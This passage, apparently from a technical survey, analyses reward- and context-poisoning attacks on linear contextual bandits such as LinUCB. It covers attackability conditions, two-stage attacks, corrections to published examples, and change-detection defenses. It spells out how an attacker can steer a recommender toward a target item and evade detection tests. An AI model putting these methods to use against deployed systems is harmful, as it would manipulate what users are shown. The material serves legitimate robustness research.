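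The vectors in the example are longer than 1, but dividing them all by 10 makes them short enough without changing which targets are attackable. After this rescaling, the version without arm 3 has an index of about 0.09 when the target's mean reward is 0.01. That index is finite only because of the length bound, without which the attacker could make α arbitrarily negative.

The true parameter θ* enters the program only through ρ. An attacker who knows the arms' feature vectors therefore lacks only the number ρ, which it can estimate from the target's genuine rewards. Missing information is a greater obstacle in combinatorial bandits, where the learner picks a set of arms at once. *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) gives a problem that can be attacked, but only if the attacker knows the environment.

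### A positive index gives a working attack

When ε* > 0, an attacker who knows θ* can solve the program and forge rewards as follows:

r̃_t = r_t if a_t is the target, and r̃_t = ⟨θ̃, x_a⟩ + η̃_t if a_t is a rival a.

Here η̃_t is fresh noise, which makes the forged rewards look less suspicious. Wang and colleagues call this the oracle null-space attack. The null space is the set of directions orthogonal to x_†, along which the attacker can change the parameter without affecting the target's reward.

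The target's genuine rewards have mean ρ, which equals ⟨θ̃, x_†⟩, so all the rewards the learner receives fit the single vector θ̃. The learner is therefore in a stationary linear bandit where the target's mean reward exceeds every other arm's by at least ε*. By the same counting argument as for Contextual ACE, any no-regret learner chooses other arms at most R̃_T/ε* = o(T) times, where R̃_T is its regret on the altered rewards. Each forgery changes the mean reward by |⟨θ̃ − θ*, x_a⟩|, which is at most 2 given the length bounds, plus some noise, so the total size of these changes is also o(T).

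The attacker can avoid the extra perturbation due to noise by adding ⟨θ̃ − θ*, x_a⟩ to the genuine reward instead of replacing it. The learner then receives a reward with the forged mean and the genuine noise.

The size of the index matters as well as its sign. Suppose arm 3 in the example is (−0.95, 0) instead of (−1, 2), a variant that Wang and colleagues mention. The target's reward of 1 must exceed both 2 + α and −0.95α, which is possible only for α between about −1.05 and −1. The index is 0.026, so a regret bound of 500 allows up to 19,500 choices of a rival, compared with 500 when the target leads by 1.

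### Why LinUCB resists when the index is negative

For the converse, Wang and colleagues show that if an attack on LinUCB succeeds, LinUCB's resulting estimate solves the program with a positive ε. Suppose the attack makes a total change of C_T = o(T), and LinUCB chooses rivals in only m = o(T) rounds and the target in the other n = T − m. Let β be the radius of LinUCB's confidence ellipsoid. The proof compares three quantities.

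- The target's estimated reward differs from ρ by roughly C_T/n + β/√n at most.
- The target's exploration bonus is at most β/√n.
- The bonus of a rival a that is not parallel to the target is at least β( ‖x_a⊥‖/√(m + λ) − b/√n ), where x_a⊥ is the part of x_a orthogonal to x_† and b is a constant.

The lower bound on a rival's bonus is the unusual step, since regret proofs need only upper bounds. It holds because choosing the target yields no data about directions orthogonal to it. LinUCB can learn about those directions only in the m rounds when it chooses something else. With n = 990,000 and m = 10,000, for instance, the target's bonus is at most about 0.001β, and a rival's is about 0.01β if its orthogonal part has length 1. (The printed bound omits the factor ‖x_a⊥‖, which affects only the constant.)

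Suppose LinUCB chooses the target in a late round. The target then has the highest upper confidence bound even though each rival has a larger bonus, so each rival's estimated reward must be below the target's, which is close to ρ. A small correction to LinUCB's estimate makes the target's reward exactly ρ, and the corrected estimate satisfies the program's first two constraints with a gap that is positive or at worst vanishingly small. If ε* is negative, no such vector exists, so the attack can't have succeeded.

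To satisfy the length constraint too, Wang and colleagues choose the regularization parameter λ so that LinUCB's estimates stay shorter than 1. They do not show that LinUCB keeps its low regret with this λ, but that matters only when the length constraint alone blocks the attack.

### What "unattackable" promises

Wang and colleagues call an environment attackable if, for every no-regret learner, there is an attack of sublinear cost that succeeds. An environment is therefore unattackable if there is some no-regret learner against which every such attack fails. Their proof uses LinUCB as that learner. An attack of sublinear cost may still succeed against other no-regret learners in the same environment.

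Explore-then-commit is a simple case. It tries all the arms for about T^(2/3) rounds, then plays the apparent best one for the remaining rounds. Its regret also grows roughly like T^(2/3), so it is a no-regret learner. In the three-arm example, an attacker can forge all the exploration rewards to fit θ = (0, −1), under which the target earns −1 and both rivals earn −2. The learner then commits permanently to the target. With a million rounds, exploration lasts 10,000 rounds and the attack cost is about 33,000. The same attack fails against LinUCB because LinUCB keeps updating, and the target's genuine rewards soon contradict the forged ones.

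A negative index therefore tells an operator that the environment can be defended with an ordinary algorithm, provided the operator uses a suitable one.

### A geometric test

Without the length bound, the program has a simple geometric counterpart. Wang and colleagues do not state it, but it follows from linear-programming duality.

Take a weighted average of the rivals' feature vectors, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The set of all such averages is the rivals' convex hull. Suppose one of them is a multiple of the target's vector, c·x_†. Then for every θ̃ that preserves the target's reward, the rivals' rewards have a weighted average of

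⟨θ̃, c·x_†⟩ = cρ.

At least one other arm has a reward of cρ or more, so the target's lead is at most ρ − cρ = ρ(1 − c). If ρ is positive and c is at least 1, the lead is zero or negative for every θ̃ the attacker could choose.

By duality, the index equals the smallest value of ρ(1 − c) over all multiples c·x_† in the rivals' convex hull, and it is unbounded if the hull contains no multiple of x_†. So for a target with a positive reward, the program has no positive solution exactly when the hull contains a point c·x_† with c ≥ 1. This means that some weighted average of the rivals equals x_† or a scaled-up copy of it.

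In the three-arm example, the average of (1, 2) and (−1, 2) is (0, 2), which is twice the target's vector. So c = 2 and ε* = 1 × (1 − 2) = −1, as before. Without arm 3, the hull is the single point (1, 2), which is not on the target's line.

The test also shows an error in another example, which Wang and colleagues use to check how well an attacker can judge attackability from data. The arms are (0, 1), (0.11, 1.1) and (−2, 0), with θ* = (0, 0.5) and the first arm as target. They give the index as 0.005, but a blend of 94.8% of the second arm and 5.2% of the third is about 1.04 times the target, so the index is about −0.02 and the environment is unattackable. Under their printed solution, the third arm would earn 1.0 and the target 0.5. They may have meant (−1, 0) for the third arm, which gives an index of about 0.0045.

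The hull also gives a more direct proof that LinUCB resists. Because upper confidence bounds are maxima over the same ellipsoid, the bound for a sum of feature vectors is at most the sum of their bounds. In the example, x_2 + x_3 = 4x_1, and therefore

4 UCB(x_1) ≤ UCB(x_2) + UCB(x_3).

Whenever the target's upper confidence bound is positive, at least one rival has a bound twice as high, so LinUCB can choose the target only when the target's bound is zero or negative. Since the target's genuine rewards average 1, an attacker must make a total change proportional to T to keep its bound that low for most of the horizon. This holds for every λ.

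It also shows what would happen if the attacker used Contextual ACE here, replacing both rivals' rewards with zero-mean noise. As long as LinUCB has chosen only rivals, the zero vector fits its data and so lies in the confidence ellipsoid with high probability. The target's upper confidence bound then stays positive, so LinUCB keeps choosing rivals. With high probability it never tries the target, and the attacker has to replace the reward in every round.

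### Zero and negative rewards

When ρ is negative, ρ(1 − c) is positive for c > 1, so the condition flips.

| Target's true mean reward ρ | No positive ε exists when the rivals' hull contains c·x_† for |
|---|---|
| positive | some c ≥ 1 |
| negative | some c ≤ 1 |
| zero | any c |

For example, suppose the three arms stay the same but θ* changes to (3, −1). The target now earns −1, and arm 2, the best arm, earns 1. The hull still meets the target's line only at c = 2, so the index is −1 × (1 − 2) = 1. The attacker forges rewards that fit (0, −1), which gives both rivals −2 and leaves the target at −1. The blend of rivals at c = 2 is twice the target, so it earns less than the target when the target's reward is negative. This blend protected the learner before, but now it helps the attacker.

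The theorem is wrong in some cases where ρ is zero. With the same arms and θ* = (1, 0), the target earns 0 and the rivals earn 1 and −1. Every θ̃ that preserves the target's reward has the form (α, 0) and gives the rivals α and −α. The target's best lead is therefore 0, so ε* = 0, and the theorem implies that no sublinear attack can promote the target against every no-regret learner.

But an attacker can promote the target by slightly lowering the target's rewards as well as changing the rivals'. It subtracts δ = T^(−1/4) from each of the target's rewards and forges the rivals' rewards to fit the parameter (0, −δ). The learner then sees mean rewards of −δ for the target and −2δ for each rival, so the target leads by δ. A learner whose regret is of order √T chooses rivals at most about √T/δ = T^(3/4) times. The changes to the target's rewards total at most δT = T^(3/4), and the changes to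 the rivals' rewards are of the same order. The total change is therefore sublinear in T, and the attack succeeds against LinUCB. Over a million rounds, the attacker subtracts about 0.03 from each of the target's rewards, or about 32,000 in total.

The program requires the target's reward to stay unchanged, which excludes this attack. The proof does not cover the attack because it assumes that the average change per round, C_T/T, shrinks faster than the rivals' bonuses, which is false here. If ρ = 0, the attacker can shift the target's reward slightly down when the hull meets the target's line only beyond c = 1, and slightly up when they meet only below c = 1. Promotion is impossible only if x_† itself lies in the rivals' hull.

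When ρ is not zero and the length bound has no effect, an index of exactly 0 means that x_† is a weighted average of its rivals. Its upper confidence bound then never exceeds the highest of theirs, so the theorem's conclusion still holds.

### Orthogonal arms and arms of equal length

An ordinary context-free bandit corresponds to arms with orthogonal feature vectors of length 1. No blend of the rivals lies on the target's line, so by the geometric test every target can be promoted. Wang and colleagues state this as a corollary of their theorem, and it agrees with the earlier attacks on context-free bandits.

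Their proof sets every rival's reward to −C for a "large enough" C. The target's lead is then ρ + C (they print C − ρ). But the program's length bound does not allow an arbitrarily large C. With K arms, the forged vector has squared length ρ² + (K − 1)C², which must be at most 1. The best the attacker can do is

ε* = ρ + √( (1 − ρ²)/(K − 1) ).

The index is positive only if ρ > −1/√K. For example, with two arms and θ* = (−0.8, 0.6), the attacker would have to lower the second arm's mean reward below −0.8, but the length bound prevents it from going below −0.6. The index is −0.2, so this environment is unattackable under the theorem but attackable under the corollary.

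The conflict comes from the choice of scale. If each arm's mean can be anywhere between −1 and 1, then θ* can have length up to √K, and with that bound the attacker succeeds for every ρ above −1. Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB has no length bound. In the two-arm case, a learner could resist only by using prior knowledge that θ* has length at most 1. The corollary holds as stated for targets with positive rewards, such as click rates.

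Equal lengths help the attacker even when the arms are not orthogonal. If all arms have length 1 and ρ is positive, the attacker can use θ̃ = ρx_†. The target then earns ρ, while each rival earns ρ times the cosine of its angle to the target, which is less than ρ. In the three-arm example, the attacker cannot promote the target because the rivals are longer than it is.

Wang and colleagues simulated 30 random arms with 10 features, scaled each arm to length 1, and redrew the whole environment until the program had a positive solution. Over 10,000 rounds, the oracle attack got LinUCB and a more robust learner to choose the target most of the time at a sublinear cost. When arms have equal length, every target with a positive reward passes the test. A target with a negative reward passes only if the convex hull of the 29 other arms does not meet its line, which happens less than 2% of the time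 for random directions. The redrawing therefore mostly discarded targets with negative rewards, so the simulations are weak evidence of how often real feature vectors protect a target.

### When the feature vectors change with the context

In most applications, the feature vectors depend on the user. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) covers this case with a result from reinforcement learning. It studies linear Markov decision processes, in which a learner moves through a series of states over H steps, and both its rewards and its movements depend linearly on features of the state and the chosen action. If H = 1, each episode is a single round of a contextual bandit, in which a context s is drawn from a fixed distribution and the learner picks an arm.

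The attacker now has a target policy, which names one arm for each context. Write t_s for the feature vector of the target arm in context s, and x_{s,a} for the vector of a rival. For H = 1, the program maximizes ε subject to the following constraints, for every context s that occurs with positive probability:

⟨θ̃, t_s⟩ ≥ ε + ⟨θ̃, x_{s,a}⟩ for every rival a,

⟨θ̃, t_s⟩ = ⟨θ*, t_s⟩.

The length of θ̃ is again bounded, this time by √d. With one context, the constraints match those of Wang and colleagues except for this bound.

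The attacker must now preserve the target's reward in every context, because the learner will collect genuine rewards in all of them. Each context s therefore fixes θ̃ in the direction of t_s. If k of these vectors are linearly independent, the attacker can change θ̃ in only d − k dimensions. If they span the whole space, then θ̃ = θ*, and the index is positive only if the target policy is already strictly the best in every context. With 30 features, 30 linearly independent target vectors span the space.

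Consider two contexts, two features and θ* = (0.6, 0.3). The attacker wants the learner to choose arm 1 in both contexts.

| | Context A | Context B |
|---|---|---|
| Arm 1 (target): vector and true mean | (0, 1), 0.3 | (1, 0), 0.6 |
| Arm 2: vector and true mean | (1, 0), 0.6 | (0, 1), 0.3 |

If only context A occurred, the attacker could forge rewards that fit the parameter (0, 0.3), and arm 2 would appear to earn nothing. Context B prevents this because the learner chooses arm 1 there and observes that the vector (1, 0) earns 0.6. Arm 2 has the same vector in context A, so this reward shows that arm 2 is better in that context. The index is −0.3, the target's true deficit in context A.

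Context B leaves the attacker one fewer dimension to choose from because the target's vector there points in a new direction. If the target's vector in context B were instead (0, 0.5) and the rival's were (0.5, 0), the second equality would repeat the first, and the parameter (0, 0.3) would put the target ahead in both contexts.

The learner also collects genuine rewards in contexts where the attacker does not want to change the learner's choice, and these rewards fix further directions of θ̃. Promoting an arm to a small group of users is therefore not necessarily easier than promoting it to everyone.

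### Why separate parameters leave the attacker free

The separate-parameter model fits this framework using the block vectors described earlier, with the context x in the chosen arm's block and zeros elsewhere. If the attacker wants the same arm in every context, all the target vectors lie in that arm's block, so they fix at most d of the Kd dimensions, however many contexts there are. With ten arms and 30 features, the attacker is free to change the parameter in at least 270 of 300 dimensions, including the other arms' entire parameter vectors.

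Contextual ACE uses this freedom by setting every rival's vector to zero, which works if the target earns a positive reward in every context. The program also lets the attacker give every rival the vector θ_† − v, where θ_† is the target arm's own vector. This puts the target ahead by ⟨v, x⟩ in context x, so the attack works if v has a positive inner product with every context. If one feature is always 1, the attacker can let v be a small positive number in that position and zero elsewhere. The target then leads by the same amount for every user, including those who give it a negative true reward. Unlike Contextual ACE, this version requires the attacker to know θ_†.

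If there are finitely many contexts and we ignore the length bound, a suitable v exists unless some weighted average of the contexts is zero. For example, if both x and −x occur, any change that puts an arm ahead in one context puts it behind in the other. Garcelon and colleagues rule this out by assuming that all mean rewards are positive.

### An index of exactly zero

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues state in their theorem that the target policy is attackable if and only if ε* > 0, but their formal proof of impossibility covers only ε* < 0. For ε* = 0, they argue impossibility only for attacks that the program describes, which leave the target's rewards unchanged.

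As with ρ = 0 above, an attacker outside that class can succeed. Let θ* = (0.5, 0.5). In context A the target has vector (0, 1) and the rival has (1, 0), so they tie at 0.5. In context B the target has (1, 0) and the rival has (0.5, 0), so the target leads by 0.25. Because the target's vectors span the space, θ̃ must equal θ*, so ε* = 0. The attacker can break the tie by adding T^(−1/4) to the target's reward in context A and changing nothing else. The total change is at most T^(3/4), and a learner with regret of order √T will choose the target in all but about T^(3/4) rounds.

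Exact ties are rare in real data, but an index close to zero is also unreliable because operators and attackers both have to compute it from estimates. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues generated synthetic decision processes with ten steps and ten features, added noise to the reward parameters, and checked whether the index kept its sign. At the highest noise level (a standard deviation of 0.2), the sign stayed the same in at least 98% of the problems whose index was above 0.1 or below −0.1, but in only 60% of those in between. Noise in the feature vectors often flipped the sign even at low levels. Operators who learn the features from data, as those of many recommender systems do, should therefore not rely on a slightly negative index for protection.

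## Attacking rewards without knowing the true parameter

The oracle null-space attack requires the target's true mean reward ρ. An attacker who doesn't know ρ has to estimate it from the target's genuine rewards, but a learner with low regret soon stops choosing a poor target, so few of these rewards arrive. Wang and colleagues address this with a two-stage attack. For the first T₁ rounds, the attacker forges every reward so that the learner keeps choosing the target. The attacker then estimates ρ, solves the attackability program with the estimate, and switches to forgeries that alter the rewards less.

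### Stage one: getting data on the target

Before the first round, the attacker looks for a vector θ₀ of length at most 1 under which the target leads every rival by as much as possible. If no vector puts the target ahead, the attacker gives up. This happens only when the target's feature vector is a weighted average of its rivals' vectors.

Otherwise the attacker reports ⟨θ₀, x_a⟩ plus fresh noise for whichever arm a the learner chooses, including the target. To LinUCB, this is an ordinary linear bandit in which the target is the best arm, so it chooses the target in all but about √T₁ of the T₁ rounds. The attacker averages the target's genuine rewards to get an estimate ρ̂ of their mean, with an error of about σ/√T₁.

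The attacker solves the program with ρ̂ in place of ρ and stops if the index is not positive. In the earlier example with arms (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2), the vector θ₀ = (0, −1) makes the target the best arm, so the attacker carries out stage one. The target's genuine rewards then average about 1 and the estimated index is about −1, so the attacker stops.

Measuring takes little effort here because the attacker is missing only one number. By contrast, *Adversarial Attacks on Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandits* gives an example that only an informed attacker can exploit. An uninformed attacker has to steer the learner through many candidate targets, and each takes many times more rounds than the one before, so the total number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of candidates.

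### Stage two and the compensating reward

If the estimated index is positive, the program also returns a vector θ̃ with ⟨θ̃, x_†⟩ = ρ̂. From round T₁ + 1 on, the attacker forges the rivals' rewards to fit θ̃ and, with one exception, leaves the target's rewards unchanged.

The exception is needed because the learner still has the target's forged rewards from stage one, which average ρ₀ = ⟨θ₀, x_†⟩ instead of ρ̂. The next time the learner chooses the target, usually almost at once, the attacker reports

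r̃ = n(ρ̂ − ρ₀) + ρ̂ + noise,

where n is the number of times the learner chose the target in stage one. Suppose the learner chose it 90 times, the forged rewards averaged 0.8, and the genuine ones averaged 0.3. Apart from noise, the compensating reward is 90 × (0.3 − 0.8) + 0.3 = −44.7. It brings the average of all 91 rewards to exactly 0.3.

One reward is enough because the target's feature vector never changes, so LinUCB's estimate depends on the target's rewards only through their sum. The few forged rewards that rivals received in stage one stay in the data uncorrected.

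### How corruption shifts LinUCB's estimate

To bound the cost, Wang and colleagues need to know how far the remaining errors can move LinUCB's estimate θ̂_t away from θ̃. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√( (θ̂_t − θ̃)ᵀ V_t (θ̂_t − θ̃) ) ≤ α_t + S_t/√λ + γ√t,

where α_t = √( d log((1 + t/λ)/δ) ) + √λ is LinUCB's usual confidence radius for noise of scale 1. S_t is the total corruption of the rivals' rewards up to round t, measured relative to θ̃, and γ is the largest corruption of any single target reward.

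A rival's reward that is off by Δ adds at most |Δ|/√λ to the error, because V_t is at least λI. Errors in the target's rewards do less damage because they are spread over many observations of the same vector. If 10,000 target rewards are each off by 0.01, the total corruption is 100, but it adds at most 0.01 × √10,000 = 1 to the bound.

Wang and colleagues conclude from the lemma that LinUCB keeps sublinear regret under any total corruption S that grows more slowly than √T. This would hold for a version of LinUCB that widened its confidence radius by S/√λ, since its regret would be of order S√T. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) derives the same rate for learners that widen the radius, and points out that the usual radius is too small under corruption.

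Ordinary LinUCB, which does not widen its radius, is much more fragile. When ε* is positive, the counting argument used for LinUCB under Contextual ACE also applies to the oracle null-space attack. The attack makes LinUCB choose the target in all but about log² T rounds, with total corruption of the same order. If the target is not truly the best arm, LinUCB's true regret is linear even though the corruption is far below √T.

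### How long stage one should last

A longer stage one gives a better estimate of ρ, but it increases the attack cost and leaves more forged rival rewards in the data. Ignoring constants, logarithms and the dimension, the lemma's terms are as follows.

- LinUCB chooses rivals about √T₁ times in stage one, so S is of order √T₁.
- The target's genuine rewards in stage two differ from ρ̂ by about 1/√T₁ on average, so γ√T is of order √(T/T₁).

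Regret relative to θ̃ is at most about √T times the estimation error, and each choice of a rival adds at least ε* to it. The number of rival choices is therefore at most of order

( √T + √(T·T₁) + T/√T₁ ) / ε*.

The attack cost is of the same order, plus T₁ for stage one and at most 2T₁ for the compensating reward. Setting T₁ = √T balances the terms that depend on T₁ and gives an attack cost of order T^(3/4).

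Wang and colleagues also attack Robust Phase Elimination, a learner designed to withstand corrupted rewards. It absorbs the errors left over from stage one, so the attacker can skip the compensating reward. But the learner's regret bound grows with the square of the corruption, which adds a term of order T₁². The best balance is now between T₁² and T/√T₁, at T₁ = T^(2/5), and the cost is of order T^(4/5). (The printed bound has √(dT) where the argument needs √d·T. Only the latter gives T^(2/5).)

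The table shows the competing terms at T = 10,000, before dividing by ε*.

| T₁ | Error in ρ̂ (both learners): T/√T₁ | Leftover forgeries, LinUCB: √(T·T₁) | Leftover forgeries, Robust Phase Elimination: T₁² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,162 | 316 | 100 |
| 40 | 1,581 | 632 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 316 | 3,162 | 1,000,000 |

At T = 10,000, T^(3/4) is 1,000 and T^(4/5) is about 1,585, so attacking the robust learner takes roughly 60% more corruption. At a million rounds, it takes twice as much (about 63,000 against 32,000). These attacks don't contradict the robust learner's guarantee, which covers only corruption below about √T, or 100 at T = 10,000.

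The bound on the attack cost, T^(3/4)/ε*, grows as the geometry approaches the boundary where attacks become impossible, because a narrower lead lets the learner choose a rival more often. When the index ε* is 0.1, the bound at 10,000 rounds is 10,000, which equals the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. When the index is 0.01, the bound becomes informative only beyond 100 million rounds.

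### A tighter count for LinUCB

The proof of the T^(3/4) bound has the same problem as the claim about LinUCB's tolerance. It uses the same bonus to bound the corrupted estimation error and to predict which arm LinUCB picks, and this is correct only if LinUCB widens its confidence radius.

A different count avoids this and gives a lower rate. The target leads by a fixed gap in stage one, so LinUCB chooses rivals only about log² T₁ times rather than √T₁ times. In stage two, once T is large, the target's estimated reward is accurate to within a small fraction of ε*. LinUCB can then choose a rival only if the rival's bonus and estimation error add up to most of the target's lead. Squaring this condition and summing over rounds, as for Contextual ACE, bounds the number of rival choices by about (T/T₁)/ε*², up to logarithmic factors.

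With T₁ = √T, the total cost is of order √T/ε*². This grows more slowly with T than the published rate, but depends more heavily on the index.

### Simulations

Wang and colleagues also ran the two-stage attack in the simulated environments described earlier (30 arms, 10 features and 10,000 rounds), using a noise scale of 0.1 and 10 runs. Like the oracle attack, it made both LinUCB and Robust Phase Elimination choose the target in most rounds, but its attack cost was higher. The cost rose almost linearly during stage one and then flattened. Robust Phase Elimination had a higher attack cost than LinUCB and chose the target less often.

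The researchers redrew each environment until it was attackable, so these runs don't test how the attack behaves when it should stop. The attack had no chance to wrongly classify an environment as attackable, and the prediction that LinUCB resists attack when the index is negative remains untested by these runs.

The target's mean reward was also easy to estimate in these environments. With 10 features and θ* of length 1, it is typically about 0.3 in absolute value. After 100 observations, the standard error of ρ̂ is 0.01, so the attacker was unlikely to misjudge the target.

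### Wrong verdicts and narrow margins

The attacker's verdict can be wrong because it relies on ρ̂. Wang and colleagues' proof requires the error in ρ̂ to be smaller than ε*, which would be hard to achieve when the index is small. The geometric test from the previous section shows that the verdict is usually more reliable than this requirement suggests. As long as the length bound has no effect, the verdict depends on ρ̂ only through its sign. If rewards are clicks, ρ̂ can't be negative, so sign errors do not arise. If rewards can be negative, the sign can be wrong. For example, when ρ is 0.01 and the noise has scale 0.1, an estimate from 100 observations has the wrong sign about 16% of the time.

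Wang and colleagues measured how often the attacker wrongly gives up in 100 trials on the three-arm environment whose index they seem to have miscalculated. This error almost disappeared once stage one lasted more than 50 rounds. At the lowest noise level, about 10 rounds were enough.

However, an attack can fail even when the verdict is correct. Suppose the third arm in that environment was meant to be (−1, 0), so the index is about 0.0045. After 100 observations with noise of scale 0.1, ρ̂ exceeds ρ by more than 0.0045 about a third of the time. In those cases, the forged rewards put the rivals above the target's genuine average, and the learner eventually switches to a rival. With T₁ = √T, the horizon must be about four million rounds for two standard errors to fit within the margin.

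### Detecting the switch

The compensating reward is the easiest part of the attack to notice. A value of −44.7 stands out among rewards between 0 and 1, and a system that accepts only clicks would reject it. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extend the two-stage attack to linear Markov decision processes and spread the compensation over many visits to the target. For a contextual bandit (H = 1), the compensation totals at most T₁. Their theorem assumes that a suitable schedule exists.

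Spreading the compensation hides the spike but not the change in the target's average. The homogeneity test in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* looks for such changes. After each round, it places an interval around an arm's running average, with half-width

√( (2σ²/n) · log(π²Kn²/(3δ)) )

after n observations. It raises an alarm if the intervals from different times have no point in common. Without an attack, the probability that it ever raises an alarm is at most δ.

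In the numerical example above, with 30 arms, σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the half-width after 90 observations is about 0.06. The compensating reward moves the target's average from 0.8 to 0.3, so the test raises an alarm in that round. If the attacker did not compensate, the genuine rewards would lower the average and set off the alarm about 30 target choices later.

The same paper shows that a context-free attacker can evade the test and succeed against UCB at a logarithmic attack cost if the first reward of the first arm chosen is low enough. If that reward exceeds the target's mean by more than the half-width for one observation (about 0.39 with the settings above), an attack that evades the test will very probably fail.

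When feature vectors vary, an operator could compare recent data with older data using the chi-square test from *Unifying Clustered and Non-stationary Bandits* (2020), which checks whether two sets of observations fit the same linear model. Wang and colleagues concede that such a test could expose their attack. They doubt an attacker could avoid the switch by using a single θ̃ from the start. In the variant where the third arm is (−0.95, 0), for instance, only a narrow range of vectors works, and the attacker would have to guess one before measuring ρ. They leave open whether any attack can beat a learner that tests for such changes.

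### Unknown horizons and cheaper attacks

The attacker needs to know T to choose T₁. If it doesn't know T, Wang and colleagues suggest starting with a guess T₀ and running the two-stage attack up to that round. If the learner is still running after round T₀, the attacker treats all the rounds so far as a new stage one, re-estimates ρ, and plans for a horizon of T₀². Starting from 10 rounds, the successive horizons are 100, 10,000 and 100 million. For Robust Phase Elimination, each horizon is the previous one raised to the power 5/2. Wang and colleagues give no full proof, but think that repeated estimation might also lower the attack cost.

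The best T₁ also depends on the learner's algorithm, so the attacker must know that algorithm. Contextual ACE, an attack for the separate-parameter model, doesn't require knowing T or the learner's algorithm. It is still unknown whether one strategy can manipulate every no-regret learner in the shared-parameter model without knowing θ*.

Later work has not settled how low the attack cost can be. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also use T₁ of order √T against a learner that plans with an optimistic model of its environment, and obtain an attack cost of order T^(3/4). When their attack returns "not attackable", another attack might still work, because the result means only that their construction could not certify success with the available data.

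Wang and colleagues left proving a lower bound on the attack cost to future work, and the lower bounds proved since then are for context-free bandits. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* proves one for attackers who do not know the learner's algorithm. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) gives matching upper and lower bounds for attacks on the past data a UCB learner starts from, when rewards are bounded. Neither paper's bounds account for the coupling between arms, which is why the attacker has to measure ρ.

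## Poisoning the contexts of all users

An attacker who poisons contexts changes the description of the user that the learner sees, but not the reward. Garcelon and colleagues show that, in the separate-parameter model, this is enough to make LinUCB choose an arm from a target set in almost every round. Their attack, ContextualConic, multiplies the context by a constant whenever LinUCB is about to choose an arm outside that set.

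### What a false context does to the data

The reward still depends on the true context x, so the attacker can only corrupt the context-reward pairs used to fit the regression. If the attacker replaces x with x̃ and the learner chooses arm a, the learner records x̃ with the reward ⟨θ_a, x⟩ + η.

The recorded reward can also be written as

r = ⟨θ_a, x̃⟩ − ⟨θ_a, x̃ − x⟩ + η.

A false context therefore has the same effect on the regression as an honest context x̃ whose reward an attacker has lowered by ⟨θ_a, x̃ − x⟩. *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack, 2021) uses this decomposition to analyse a learner designed to withstand corruption of both rewards and contexts. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Garcelon and colleagues similarly objected that, since rewards are linear in the context, corrupting one seemed equivalent to corrupting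 the other.

The equivalence holds only for an existing record. An attacker who poisons contexts must act before the learner chooses an arm, and can't set the size of the resulting error because it depends on the chosen arm's unknown vector θ_a. All arms share one context in this model, so the attacker can't falsify it for a single arm. The false context may also change which arm the learner picks. Unlike a forged reward, it alters V_a as well as the estimate.

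### Stretching the context

In each round, the attacker computes which arm LinUCB would choose for the true context. It then sends

x̃_t = αx_t if that arm is outside the target set, and x̃_t = x_t otherwise.

The factor is α = 2/ν, where ν is a positive lower bound on the best target arm's reward in any context. Garcelon and colleagues assume the attacker knows ν. They argue that an advertiser could estimate ν from earlier campaigns for the same product and pick its target ads with this in mind. The attacker does not need to know any θ_a.

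Suppose every observation of a rival a comes from a stretched context. Ridge regression then returns

θ̃_a = (λI + α² Σ x_s x_sᵀ)⁻¹ Σ r_s αx_s = (1/α) · ((λ/α²)I + Σ x_s x_sᵀ)⁻¹ Σ r_s x_s.

The right-hand side is 1/α times the ridge estimate from the true contexts with a smaller regularization parameter. That estimate approaches θ_a as data accumulate, so LinUCB's estimate approaches θ_a/α.

For example, if the target always earns at least ν = 0.4, then α = 5. When a rival earns 0.9 from some user, LinUCB records that reward with a context five times too long, so it predicts 0.9/5 = 0.18 for the user's true context. The target looks better because it earns at least 0.4 in that context. Since no mean reward exceeds 1, every rival appears to earn at most 1/α = ν/2, and the best target leads by at least ν/2.

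Any α above 1/ν would put a target ahead. The extra factor of 2 provides the margin and lets the attack work even if the attacker overestimates ν by a factor of less than two. A much smaller α would often be enough, since it only has to exceed the largest ratio between a rival's reward and the best target's reward in the same context. If all click rates lie between 1% and 5%, that ratio is at most 5, whereas 2/ν = 2/0.01 = 200. To choose the smaller α, however, the attacker must know how high the rivals' rewards can be.

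Stretching also makes LinUCB confident sooner. Suppose there is a single feature, equal to 1 for every user, and a rival with θ_a = 0.9. There is no noise, and λ and the radius β_a both equal 1. After choosing the rival once, LinUCB calculates the following for the next user.

| | True context | Context stretched by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| V_a | 2 | 26 |
| b_a | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Estimated reward | 0.45 | 0.17 |
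| Bonus | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| Upper confidence bound | 1.16 | 0.37 |

After one stretched observation, which adds 25 to V_a instead of 1, the rival's upper confidence bound is below the target's true reward of 0.4. If the attacker instead replaced the rival's rewards with zeros, LinUCB would need six observations to bring the bound that low, because the attack would lower only the estimate and the bonus would shrink at its usual rate.

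The cost of each attacked round is ‖αx − x‖ = (α − 1)‖x‖, which is 4 for a context of length 1 when α = 5. This cost is in units of feature length, so it can't be compared directly with the cost of a reward attack.

### Why the target's data stay clean

The attack depends on LinUCB choosing the same arm for αx as for x. For any positive α,

UCB_a(αx) = ⟨θ̂_a, αx⟩ + β_a √(α² xᵀ V_a⁻¹ x) = α · UCB_a(x).

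Stretching the context multiplies every arm's upper confidence bound by the same factor, so the arms keep their order and LinUCB chooses the rival that the attacker predicted. Only that rival's data then contain the stretched context. If LinUCB chose a target arm instead, the target's estimate would start to shrink too.

ContextualConic thus never changes the choice in the round it attacks, but lowers the rival arm's estimated reward for later rounds. The attacker could instead turn the context in a direction that makes the algorithm choose a target arm immediately, as Garcelon and colleagues do in attacks confined to one user. But it would then have to repeat the attack each time that user returned, and the false contexts would enter the target arm's own data.

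This dependence on scaling is also why the guarantee covers LinUCB but not every no-regret learner. Under Contextual ACE, the altered rewards fit one consistent problem whatever the learner does. Under ContextualConic, the rewards fit the vectors θ_a/α for rivals and θ_a for targets only if the learner never chooses a target in a stretched context. A learner that treats unusually long contexts differently could violate this condition.

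### A square instead of a cube

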